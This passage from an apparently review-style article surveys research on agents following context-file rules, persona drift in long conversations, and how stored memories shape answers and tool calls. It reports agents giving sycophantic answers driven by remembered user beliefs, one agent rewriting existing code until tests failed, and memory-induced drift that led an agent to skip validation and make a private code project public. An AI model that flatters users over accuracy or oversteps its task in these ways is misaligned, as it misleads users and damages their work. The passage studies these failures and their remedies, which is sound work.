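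Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the required comment on 60.0% of functions when the instruction file had 25 lines, 65.2% at 100 lines, 67.7% at 250 and 64.0% at 500. In the 250-line file, compliance was 67.7% with the rule on line 2 and 61.8% with it on the last line, a difference that chance could explain. Spreading the project's instructions over several files had no clear effect. When a second file contradicted the rule by prohibiting ordinary comments inside functions, compliance was 64.1%, compared with 63.7% without the contradiction.

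The evidence for no effect is stronger for file length and contradiction than for position and the number of files. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about ten to one for length and nearly twenty to one for contradiction. For position and the number of files, the data exclude only differences larger than about six percentage points. McMillan didn't test files of several thousand lines, which some projects have.

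The task mattered much more. Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 84.4% of functions when it built a button, but to only 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Within sessions, the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function. The fall was about 17% when the agent built an analytics dashboard and 4.5% in the sidebar task, but there was no overall decline when it added a login system.

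In the dashboard task, among functions in component files, which hold the reusable parts of a page, 98% of those written first to third had the comment, compared with only 14% of those written sixteenth or later. Compliance in page and layout files stayed high throughout. So the decline depends on both what the agent is writing and how much it has already written. A reminder midway through the work might help, though McMillan didn't test one. Each session was also a single request, so the study doesn't show how well agents follow rules in longer conversations, where the harness may replace older text with a summary that omits them.

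### Rules in real projects

Voria and colleagues studied rules that people had written for their own projects. They compared the rules in 621 versions of context files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

To check the rules, the researchers turned them into scripts. A language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions from the files and classified 6,552 of them as explicit, concrete and visible in the resulting files. For example, a rule that method names must use camelCase qualifies because a script can inspect every name in a commit. For each qualifying rule, another model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, in which one commit followed the rule and the other broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and its results largely matched those of a separately written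 script. This produced scripts for 4,123 rules, but agents had made relevant commits for only 2,053 of them.

The 59.8% average and the nearly all-or-nothing split described earlier come from those 2,053 rules. Copilot averaged 66.0%, Claude Code 52.2% and Codex 51.2%. After the researchers excluded rules with few relevant commits, only the gap between Copilot and Claude Code remained statistically significant, and it was small. The agents also worked in different projects under different rules, so the figures don't show which agent would follow rules more often in the same project. Agents followed rules about how to write code more often (63.6%) than rules about testing (49.2%).

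Some of the rules that agents always followed probably describe what they would have done anyway. *Harness-IF* identified rules that oppose a model's usual behaviour, partly by running tasks with the rules removed. Twelve models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of all the rules that applied, and every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on the rules that opposed the usual behaviour. The overall scores include those rules, which account for about half the verdicts, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is larger, at roughly 12 points on average.

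The percentages are rough because a model judge contributed to 86.8% of the verdicts, and in an earlier check its verdicts matched a human's only 69.0% of the time. But the gap was larger when programs did all the judging.

### Whether context files help

An agent can follow a context file without doing better work. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four coding agents 438 tasks from real Python projects, with and without context files. Model-generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5 points on one set of tasks and 2 points on the other. Files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files also raised costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

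The agents responded to the files by running more tests, searching more of the project and using more of its own tools. With developers' files, GPT-5.2 also used 20% more reasoning tokens. So a context file can make an agent work more thoroughly, which is one form of depth, without helping it solve more tasks. However, the study's tests checked only whether the code worked, so a rule about naming or style could have made the code more consistent without affecting the results.

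*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect on success in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs with no context and 55.6% with the full file in its system prompt. Codex passed 58.8% and 56.9%, respectively. This is weak evidence of no effect, since a study of this size would miss even a true difference of 30 points almost half the time. The near misses are more informative. In Khatri's reading, the agents mostly failed because of design or implementation mistakes that nothing in the context files would have prevented.

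One file, which warned that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes, did seem to change how Claude Code worked. The agent ran the whole suite an average of 2.44 times with the file and 3.67 times without it. That comparison covers very few tasks, but it may help explain why studies disagree about whether such files make agents more efficient. A warning about slow tests can save time, while a long description of the project gives the agent more to read. Voria and colleagues cite research by Lulla and colleagues that associated AGENTS.md files with 28.6% less running time, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs.

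### Outdated rules

A context file can also be wrong. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which nobody had edited 73.8% of such files since adding them. Another study found that 23.0% of 356 public repositories had context files that referred to code that no longer existed.

To see what agents do with outdated rules, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the rules file required one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages while the code used a logging library. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature that involved four or five such choices. They followed the file in 90.1% of choices and the code in 4.2%.

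Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but in those runs it still followed the file in 86.2% of choices. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in two of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Compliance is much higher here than for the comment rules, probably because an agent adding a status message already has to choose how to show it and the rule only settles that choice, whereas it can finish a function without writing the comment. The newer models and small projects may also have helped.

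Xu and Wu largely solved the problem by adding one sentence to the user's personal context file, instructing the agents to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation and to report the conflict. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices, and neither rewrote existing code. Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to the instruction hierarchy, since the file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output. The result fits that explanation, but an explicit instruction about which source to trust might work whatever the cause.

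The sentence also depends on the code being right. A team moving from `print` to logging may update its context file before its code, and the sentence could then keep agents using `print`. The risk would be greater if the file prohibited logging customers' addresses and the old code logged them.

### From comments and conventions to tone and conduct

Comment rules are hard to misunderstand, so they are good for measuring how often an agent misses a clear instruction. But agents may follow other rules more or less reliably. They might follow "Don't delete files without asking" more reliably, because it applies less often and probably fits the model's training. They could be much less reliable with a rule that needs judgement or conflicts with what the model was trained to do.

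The group of rules in *Harness-IF* closest to tone and depth covers output control. Models followed 70.9% of these, the lowest rate of the six groups in its coding tasks, compared with 82.6% for numerical limits. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models lost marks mainly on style instructions, but the benchmark puts its conflicts in those instructions, so they may not be harder in themselves. Neither result is strong evidence of whether an agent stays warm or formal. A rule about tone is also less clear-cut than one about comments, since one stiff sentence doesn't necessarily make a friendly reply unfriendly.

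Rules about an agent's conduct are harder to study from finished code. A commit doesn't show whether the agent ran a test or asked permission, so Voria and colleagues had to leave out many such rules. Even among the 99 security rules they expected to be visible in files, only 18 reached the final analysis.

The most worrying result comes from the study of open-source contribution rules mentioned earlier, which Tsuchida and colleagues cite. Some projects' rules required the agent to reject the contribution, and all four models had a compliance rate of 0% on these rules, even with the exact text in the prompt. Obeying them meant not doing the task at all, whereas adding a comment takes a few characters and leaves the task intact. Many limits on conduct also require an agent to stop, so a developer should test them in cases where the agent can comply only by leaving the job unfinished.

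## How a prompted persona changes over a long conversation

In McMillan's coding sessions, compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions, even though each session had only a single request. In a conversation, the user's later messages also add to the context, and the persona set by the system prompt may fade, which researchers call persona drift. For example, a tutor prompted to teach by asking questions may gradually start giving the answers.

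A model with no assigned persona can drift too, away from the helpful assistant its vendor trained it to be. So a model may move towards the assistant character or away from it, depending on which character it starts with.

### Measuring drift

One method is to ask the model the same questions at intervals and compare the answers. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, did this with simulated clients seeking advice, asking about their concerns, emotions and motivations. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. The drift at turn t is then

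D_t = 1 − cos(E(A_0), E(A_t))

Here A_0 is the answer before the conversation, A_t is the answer at turn t and E is the embedding model. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so an unchanged answer gives a drift of 0. The calculation doesn't require a judge, but it can't distinguish losing the persona from a reasonable change, such as a worried client becoming calmer after good advice.

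Asking questions in the middle of a conversation can affect what follows. To avoid this, *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) copied the conversation at each chosen point, asked one question in the copy and then discarded the copy. Direct questions may also miss drift, because a model can describe its persona accurately while no longer acting like it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) instead used a panel of models to rate ordinary replies. With open models, researchers can also measure drift in the numbers the model computes internally.

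### Drift in older and newer models

In early tests, reported in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots with fixed instructions talk to each other. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds.

Newer models still drift from their personas. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. The models' knowledge of the character, their style and their consistency all declined, even though every conversation fitted within the model's context limit. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost some.

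In Leins and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Judges rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages, half of them the student's. Some of this decline may be natural, since a student who has already described a symptom has less reason to mention it again. The study had no human conversations for comparison.

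Ding and colleagues used 57 real coding sessions to test whether models drift away from their trained assistant persona. After a long session, a model that normally said it had no preferences might name Python as its favourite language. The main comparison used one session and rated how assistant-like each model's answers were on a scale of 0 to 3. Of the 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session than after meaningless text of the same length. In a later test, Claude Opus 5's score dropped by 1.20 points and GPT-6's hardly dropped at all.

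The size of the effect is uncertain, because judges disagreed even about the direction of the average change across all 57 sessions. The timing is clearer, since the shift was already there at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly.

### Context length and attention

Li and colleagues attributed drift partly to attention. A model gives each token in its context a weight, and the weights add up to one, so the system prompt's share tends to shrink as the conversation grows. Their remedy, split-softmax, keeps that share up and compared well with two other methods. That result is good evidence that attention contributed to drift in the models of that time.

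Length alone is a weaker explanation. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran scripted conversations in which models debugged a web application under eight formatting rules. Adding about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of 20 cloud tools generally led to more violations. For two models, Gamage also tried slightly longer neutral descriptions, which accounted for only 38% of the increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B.

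Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that personas faded faster when users asked for practical help than when they interviewed the character, even after accounting for the number of tokens. Attention could still be part of the cause, since a model may attend more to relevant text than to padding.

### Imitation of earlier turns

Each reply becomes part of the conversation history, and a model tends to continue the patterns in that history. Luo and Laban tested this influence by changing only the labels that showed who had said what, so that each model's own turns were marked as its own. Human annotators found that a model had taken on its partner's role in 9% to 82% of conversations with the usual labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels. Persona drift also fell, though not on every question for every model. Because only the labels changed, a longer context can't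 explain the difference.

Imitation can also move a conversation towards a characteristic end point, called an attractor state. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When copies of one model debated each other, their replies started out much like other models' and ended in a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when the copies had no sides to defend. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

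Ko and Geiping also describe Anthropic's 2025 finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. Anthropic called this end point "spiritual bliss". Copying may amplify a small tendency, but the differences between models suggest that training largely determines which tendency is amplified.

### The pull of the trained assistant

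In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study, the answers of models playing fictional characters became more like those of the same models with no persona. By the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the two. Models playing a character were at first more willing to answer harmful requests, but this difference also shrank. Drift can therefore make a model playing a villain safer, though it can also reduce the usefulness of one playing a tutor.

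Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character inside three open models. They worked in four steps:

1. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five prompts per role. They also collected answers from the model as its normal self.
2. A judge model picked out the answers that stayed in role.
3. For each role, they averaged the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute for each token.
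4. They subtracted the average of the role-playing activations from the average for the normal answers.

The resulting direction in the space of activations is called the Assistant Axis. Projecting a reply's activations onto it gives a number that is high when the model is behaving as the assistant. Moving the activations away from the assistant end changed what the model wrote. When asked to play a debugger, Qwen 3 32B normally gave its name as Qwen, but after this change it introduced itself as Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience.

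Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations with a simulated user in each of four areas, each lasting up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in coding and writing but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Where a reply fell on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply.

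Coding conversations are mostly bounded tasks and technical questions, which call for an assistant. In the other conversations, users disclosed painful feelings or pressed the model to describe its own experience. This difference also helps explain why the fictional characters faded faster when users wanted practical help. Such requests keep a model in its default assistant role, and they draw a model playing a vampire or a cartoon villain back towards that role.

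Ding and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict the finding that coding is stable. Lu and colleagues measured the model's replies during short, simulated coding chats, while Ding and colleagues interrupted much longer sessions with personal questions. The two measures may also capture different things, since Ding and colleagues couldn't reproduce their scores by steering a model along an axis of this kind.

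### Limiting movement along the axis

To stop a model from moving too far, Lu and colleagues adjusted its activations as it wrote, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 8, the minimum is 0, so nothing changes.

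Capping several layers at once cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in tests that assigned the model a harmful persona. It did not lower the model's overall performance on four tests of ability. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B originally endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. In a replay with capping, it acknowledged the user's distress and suggested talking to other people.

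Capping has limits as a safeguard. Without capping, the harmful personas worked at least 65% of the time, so more than a quarter of attempts would still succeed with it. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and Lu and colleagues tested it only on open, non-reasoning models. Because capping holds a model near its default character, it would probably weaken a prompted persona that is far from that default.

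Not all unwanted behaviour depends on the axis. In *Social Priors* (2026), fine-tuning moved models away from the assistant end and changed how they behaved towards others, and capping did little to reverse this. With capping, the average transfer fell from $4.01 to $3.29 for a model with antisocial training and from $5.78 to $5.55 for one with prosocial training.

### Losing the system prompt

In February 2026, a personal agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began referring to Paul as someone else. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) reports that the harness had included the persona in the system prompt when it started a session but omitted it whenever the session resumed. The conversation history remained, including everything the agent had said as Paul. Fraile Navarro had first suspected the automated "heartbeat" messages that the harness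 sent to keep the agent checking for work, but they never caused the problem in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt.

Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault in an experiment published in October 2026. The harness sent the agent between one and 15 heartbeats, and then the user wrote to it. When the system prompt contained the persona on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When it contained the persona only on the first turn, 37 of 40 failed. In those sessions, the agent treated Paul as someone else, didn't recognise that the user was writing to it, or replied with a code meant for heartbeats. These included all ten sessions with just one heartbeat, so the failures didn't result from a gradual loss of the persona.

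The conversation history could sometimes preserve the persona. In 20 sessions, the agent lost its system prompt just after a conversation with a person that included many details about Paul, rather than just after a heartbeat, and it never disowned Paul. Restoring the system prompt also fixed the problem in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it.

Users may not notice that an agent has lost its persona. Some agents chatted normally again after the user corrected them, but when Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these "who am I talking to right now?", only one answered as Paul. Most of the others called themselves Claude, which fits the idea that models are pulled back towards the assistant persona they were trained to have. All 17 agents that still had the persona in their system prompt answered as Paul.

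The study covers one persona on one model. The missing text also included instructions about heartbeats and the chat channel, and their absence may have caused some of the 37 failures. The identity question provides clearer evidence. The remedy is for the harness to send the full system prompt with every call.

### Prohibitions and requirements

Gamage's eight rules were five prohibitions and three requirements. The table shows compliance at turn 5 and turn 25, without the extra tool descriptions. Each percentage comes from 30 runs.

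| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 → 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 → 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| Never use "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Begin with a status label | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
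| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% |

The results only partly support Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions fade while requirements persist. Most of the prohibitions barely faded, and Qwen 3.5 often left out the required audit tag, though Mistral Large 3 always included it at both turns. The prohibition on bullet points faded most, but the final request was for a detailed incident report, which models have a strong habit of writing with bullet points. Gemma 4 31B kept all eight rules in every one of these runs, so the fading isn't universal.

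Imitation may explain part of the difference. Each reply with the incident number gives the model an example to copy. A reply that avoids bullet points provides no such obvious example, and a single reply that uses them gives the model an example of breaking the rule. Gamage favours attention as the main cause but acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two.

The rules also came from a file that the model read on its second turn, so they did not have the authority of a system prompt. Whether a rule such as "never reveal a password" would fade in the same way is untested. Still, the results show that monitoring one rule can miss violations of another. A check for the incident number alone would have shown perfect compliance, even though Mistral broke the bullet-point rule in 80% of runs.

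### Which reminders help

Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every seven to ten turns, depending on the model, but none of the experiment's three conditions included a repeat. In a study published in September 2026, Leins and colleagues tested reminders in 1,200 conversations with the simulated student. Some reminders came at three fixed points, and others came only when the symptom score had moved too far from its first value. The decline in the table is the rate at which the score fell once reminders could take effect.

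| Reminder | Timing | Reduction in decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.6 |
| Two sentences pointing to the persona | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| Two sentences pointing to the persona | After drift | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full persona description | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full persona description | After drift | 38% | 12.9 |
| Specific correction | After drift | 87% | 18.9 |

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder brought no clear overall benefit, and it didn't reduce the number of reminders because the score crossed the threshold so often. Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than referring back to it. For the student with moderate symptoms, the two-sentence reminder had no statistically significant effect.

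For the specific correction, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with the first ratings and wrote two to four sentences about what to change. The 87% result for this correction probably overstates how well it worked, because the correction used the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. It also aimed to return the student to its first performance, whether or not that was a good portrayal.

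Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. With fixed timing, scores fell by about five points between ratings when there was no reminder, but changed by less than one point when there was. Part of that difference comes from the steep fall at the start, before any reminders. Giving five reminders instead of three slowed the overall decline only slightly.

A short reminder of about 78 tokens worked much better in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, bringing nearly every model close to the top rating. But the reminder told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences, which practically answered some of the test questions. On new formatting tasks, an exchange that didn't mention the persona helped just as much as the reminder. Repeating the full persona description at fixed intervals is a sensible starting point, because it needs no monitoring and had more effect than a brief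 pointer.

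## How stored memories change answers and actions

A reminder can keep a persona going within one conversation, but the next conversation starts without it. To carry a user's preferences between conversations, a system has to store them and put them back into the context later.

### From a remark to a line in the context

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe the usual process as extraction followed by retrieval. In the notation used earlier, it is

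M = Extract(D), then m = Retrieve(x, M)

Here D is the user's past conversations, M is the store of memories, x is the current request and m is the set of memories the system adds to the context.

Suppose a user who looks after servers writes, in a chat about backups, "Just tell me yes or no and what broke. I can't stand padding." After that turn, or at the end of the session, a model reads the conversation and decides what to keep. *MemBubble* (2026) includes instructions for this job. The model should record lasting information about the user, such as tastes, occupation and limits the user sets, and be able to support each item with the user's own words. It should leave out passing moods, one-off requests and facts about the assistant. The model might write "User likes short, blunt answers," which omits that the remark was about backup checks.

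Systems store these lines in different ways. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial systems. Mem0 keeps short pieces of text, Zep connects them in a graph, and MemOS adds details such as the period a memory applies to. Some personal agents write notes to files as they work.

The simplest approach is to add every memory to each new request. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaked system prompts suggest the major chatbots usually do this. Other systems add only the memories closest in meaning to the request, using the same cosine comparison as the drift measure above. *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 25 psychological tasks to compare several approaches, including adding the whole record, the last six entries or the six most similar ones. In those tests, memory mostly made the agent's choices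 more predictable.

The next week, the user asks, "Did last night's backup work?" The memory helps the agent answer well: "No. It failed at 02:14 because the disk was full." Then the user says, "Write to the customers whose files we lost." The same memory is in the context, but the customers never asked for bluntness, and a two-line letter would probably make things worse. The agent should ignore the preference when writing the letter, though it could still follow it when telling the user that the letter is ready.

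A memory placed in the system prompt takes priority over the user's requests, so a paraphrase of a passing remark may influence the agent more than the user intended.

### How well agents follow preferences

Early tests of whether models follow users' preferences kept those preferences in the conversation, without a memory system. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), users state a preference, such as disliking jazz, and later ask a question whose ordinary answer would conflict with it, such as what to do in New Orleans. After ten unrelated turns, most models' answers fit the preference less than 10% of the time.

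The models often still had the information. On restaurant questions, one sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy after ten turns from 7% to 91%, and o1-preview's from 50% to 98%. After 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, accuracy with the reminder was still 98% for o1-preview but only 5% for Gemini.

Newer models show the same decline. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and five other models with histories of 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. Scores fell as the history grew, and fell further when most of the unrelated conversation came after the preference. Models also did worse when users only hinted at what they liked. A reminder helped GPT-5 about as much as retrieving the five most relevant turns, but retrieval worked better once the history reached 247,000 tokens. Each result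 comes from a single run.

Those preferences were mostly about content. The best evidence on tone comes from *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which put about 150 facts and preferences for each of ten invented users directly into the prompt. Five of the items concerned manner: a role, a style, a tone, a nickname, and a habit such as using emojis. The models then wrote formal messages to people such as tax officials and lawyers. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message and left out the debatable cases.

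Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 all applied 87% to 89% of the suitable preferences. A short line in a block of memories is evidently much easier to use than a remark made somewhere in a long conversation. Still, the models missed about one suitable preference in eight, though all of them could list every preference when asked.

The models also applied many unsuitable preferences, from 41% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Gemini 3 Pro. In one loan application, a model greeted the bank officer as "Financial Wizard". Gemini applied suitable and unsuitable preferences at almost the same rate, so it barely distinguished between them. In the two model families where the researchers compared versions with and without reasoning, reasoning raised both rates.

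Retrieving fewer memories doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found that memory systems returned entries even when nothing stored was related to the request. Per token, models gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the request. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references without memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval and 38.0 with a more elaborate system called MemU. The score without memory was easy to get because the model had little personal information to mention, but that doesn't explain the gap between the two memory systems.

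### Effects on tool calls

A memory can change not only the text an agent writes but also the settings it chooses when it calls a tool, which users rarely inspect. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* using MEMDRIFT, a set of 105 invented tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. In one task, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue and has a memory of how the user skims novels. The agent may then choose "quick" validation over "comprehensive", although the user's reading habits are irrelevant to the task.

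The researchers ran each task with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories showing a trait such as impatience, thrift or comfort with risk. For each task, they listed the settings that mattered for performance, safety, security or the law. The degradation rate is

r = (important settings that changed to a worse value) / (all important settings)

Each change is measured against the run without memories. If a task has four important settings and the memories make two of them worse, r is 0.5. Across eight models, r averaged 0.38 to 0.83 with the trait memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with the neutral ones. The low rates with neutral memories show that extra text alone does little harm.

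These are worst-case rates, because another model rewrote the scenarios over four attempts to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. The memories also often shared words with the tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues replaced them with memories of the same trait from a different scenario, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4. Shared wording explains much of the drift in some models, but not all of it.

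Real tools have similar weak points. A scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 10% as having settings that such memories might affect. The researchers again tried to cause drift, using scenarios built for 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and three of the others. In one case, the agent made a private code project public.

The drift also affects depth. The memories about impatience led agents to skip validation, and the memories about simplicity led them to log less. The user who likes short, blunt answers could therefore get less thorough work without having asked for it. Dabas and colleagues also found that memory systems often stored a preference without its personal context, so that it looked like a general instruction. This makes it harder for a model to recognise the memory as irrelevant.

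### Remembered beliefs and sycophancy

An agent's memory stores users' beliefs as well as their preferences. If a user once said that the Great Wall is visible from space, the agent may repeat the claim when the user later asks a neutral question about the wall. This is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Training can produce sycophancy without any memory, but memory can bring back a belief that the user hasn't mentioned in the current conversation.

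Pulipaka and colleagues paired 200 neutral questions with memories of related beliefs and tested 18 models. Average failure rates by subject ranged from 88.9% for health to 98.6% for finance. The rates were substantially lower with memory switched off, so the memories caused many of the failures.

The rates overstate how often a single answer goes wrong, because a question counted as a failure if any of three answers was sycophantic. If the answers are independent, the health figure could reflect a failure rate as low as 52% per answer. The finance figure comes from only four questions. More importantly, a search program varied the memories and questions to find combinations that made models fail. Cases selected this way can't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong, although Pulipaka and colleagues argue that their sycophancy cases approximate the risk in real use. The test is more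 useful for comparing models. GPT-5.2 failed on 59% of the questions, while Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 failed on all of them.

The choice of memory system also affects accuracy. Xiang and colleagues compared seven systems with an approach that gave the model the full history. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash on five kinds of task: answering factual questions despite a misleading memory, recognising where a preference doesn't apply, following evidence that contradicts a memory, using a valid preference, and using the latest version of a preference that has changed.

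| Memory | Facts | Scope | Evidence | Valid preference | Changed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 62 | 79 | 60 | 60 | 78 |
| Simple retrieval | 59 | 79 | 84 | 49 | 78 |
| A-Mem | 61 | 83 | 83 | 58 | 73 |
| MemoryBank | 59 | 80 | 53 | 49 | 74 |
| SuperMemory | 59 | 74 | 1 | 42 | 73 |
| MemGPT | 56 | 70 | 35 | 38 | 75 |
| Mem0 | 63 | 28 | 42 | 55 | 57 |
| LightMem | 59 | 33 | 4 | 35 | 51 |

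The model answered 74% of the factual questions correctly with no memory, and was less accurate with every form of memory. On the other tasks, the systems differed greatly. None of the seven beat the full history at using a valid preference, though all of them did with Qwen3-8B, a small model.

The table includes errors other than sycophancy. The scope tasks include cases like the blunt letter, such as a team report that needs detail even though the user prefers concise writing. With Mem0, the model gave wrong answers in 72% of the scope tasks but over-applied a preference in only 21%. Many of the other errors may come from details that Mem0 failed to store or retrieve. But with Qwen3-8B, 61% to 62% of the errors under Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem occurred even though the system had retrieved the relevant memory.

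Bensal and colleagues trace much of the sycophancy to extraction. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception or a dubious moral rule, then tested the model on a related question. They measured how often the model gave the user's wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without any history. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time with the full conversation, 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. On science questions, the rate never exceeded 4%.

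The full conversation contained the same misconception, but also the assistant's replies. Instructions like those in *MemBubble* limit memories to information about the user, so a correction by the assistant has no obvious place in them. Consistent with this, Mem0's rate was about the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7%) or criticised the idea (42.1%). When the user accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9%, since the retraction came from the user. Very little text can change an answer, as Mem0 added an average of only 1.3 memories, or 47 tokens, per moral question.

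### Agents that write their own notes

Self-improving agents decide for themselves what to save, including reusable procedures for later tasks. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two such agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, with 16 models. Each of 1,600 tasks had two chats. The user made a doubtful claim in the first, and the second started afresh, so only the agent's notes could connect them.

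In one task, the user insisted that throwing things away was never right and recommended "Sentimental Archiving", which meant keeping and cataloguing everything. The agent saved this as the user's preferred method. In the next chat, the user didn't mention the method but asked for a decluttering guide for clients, and the agent told the clients to catalogue every item.

Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and in 35.6% when it hadn't. The second figure is well above zero because a model can arrive at the same bad advice on its own. The agents chose which claims to save, so the saved ones may have been more persuasive. Even among runs of the same task, though, the rate was 28.4 percentage points higher when the agent had saved the claim. Half the claims came from *PersistBench* and half from a test of sycophancy, so these rates don't describe ordinary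 use.

The agent's notes often made a claim sound more certain than the user had. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim as a settled preference, a fact or a standard procedure, and in 25.0% it left out that the claim came from the user. In later sessions the agent can't see the original chat, so it can't recover any doubt or source that the notes left out.

Newer models fail less often. With Hermes-Agent, the overall failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models from four vendors, failures were still 2.4 times as common when the agent had saved the claim (40.8% compared with 16.8%).

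### What the remedies cost

A system can instruct the model to use memories selectively, filter them before they reach the model, or control what gets stored. The table compares some of these remedies, with figures from before and after each one.

| Remedy and test | Unwanted influence | Useful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to apply only suitable preferences; Yoon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | Unsuitable preferences applied: 86% → 13% | Suitable preferences applied: 89% → 85% |
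| The same instruction; GPT-5.2 | 41% → 22% | 87% → 87% |
| Instruction to ignore irrelevant memories; Dabas and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Settings made worse: 50% → 33% | Not measured |
| A second model selects memories; Pulipaka and colleagues | Memories misused in unrelated subjects: 50% → 31%; sycophancy almost unchanged | Failures to use helpful memories: 19% → 27% |
| Strict similarity threshold; same test | Misuse: 50% → 0%; sycophancy: 88% → 14% | Failures: 20% → 97% |
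| Warning that memories may be mere opinions; Bensal and colleagues, Mem0 | Switches to the user's wrong moral answer: 41% → 27% | Correct answers on a recall test: 74% → 73% |
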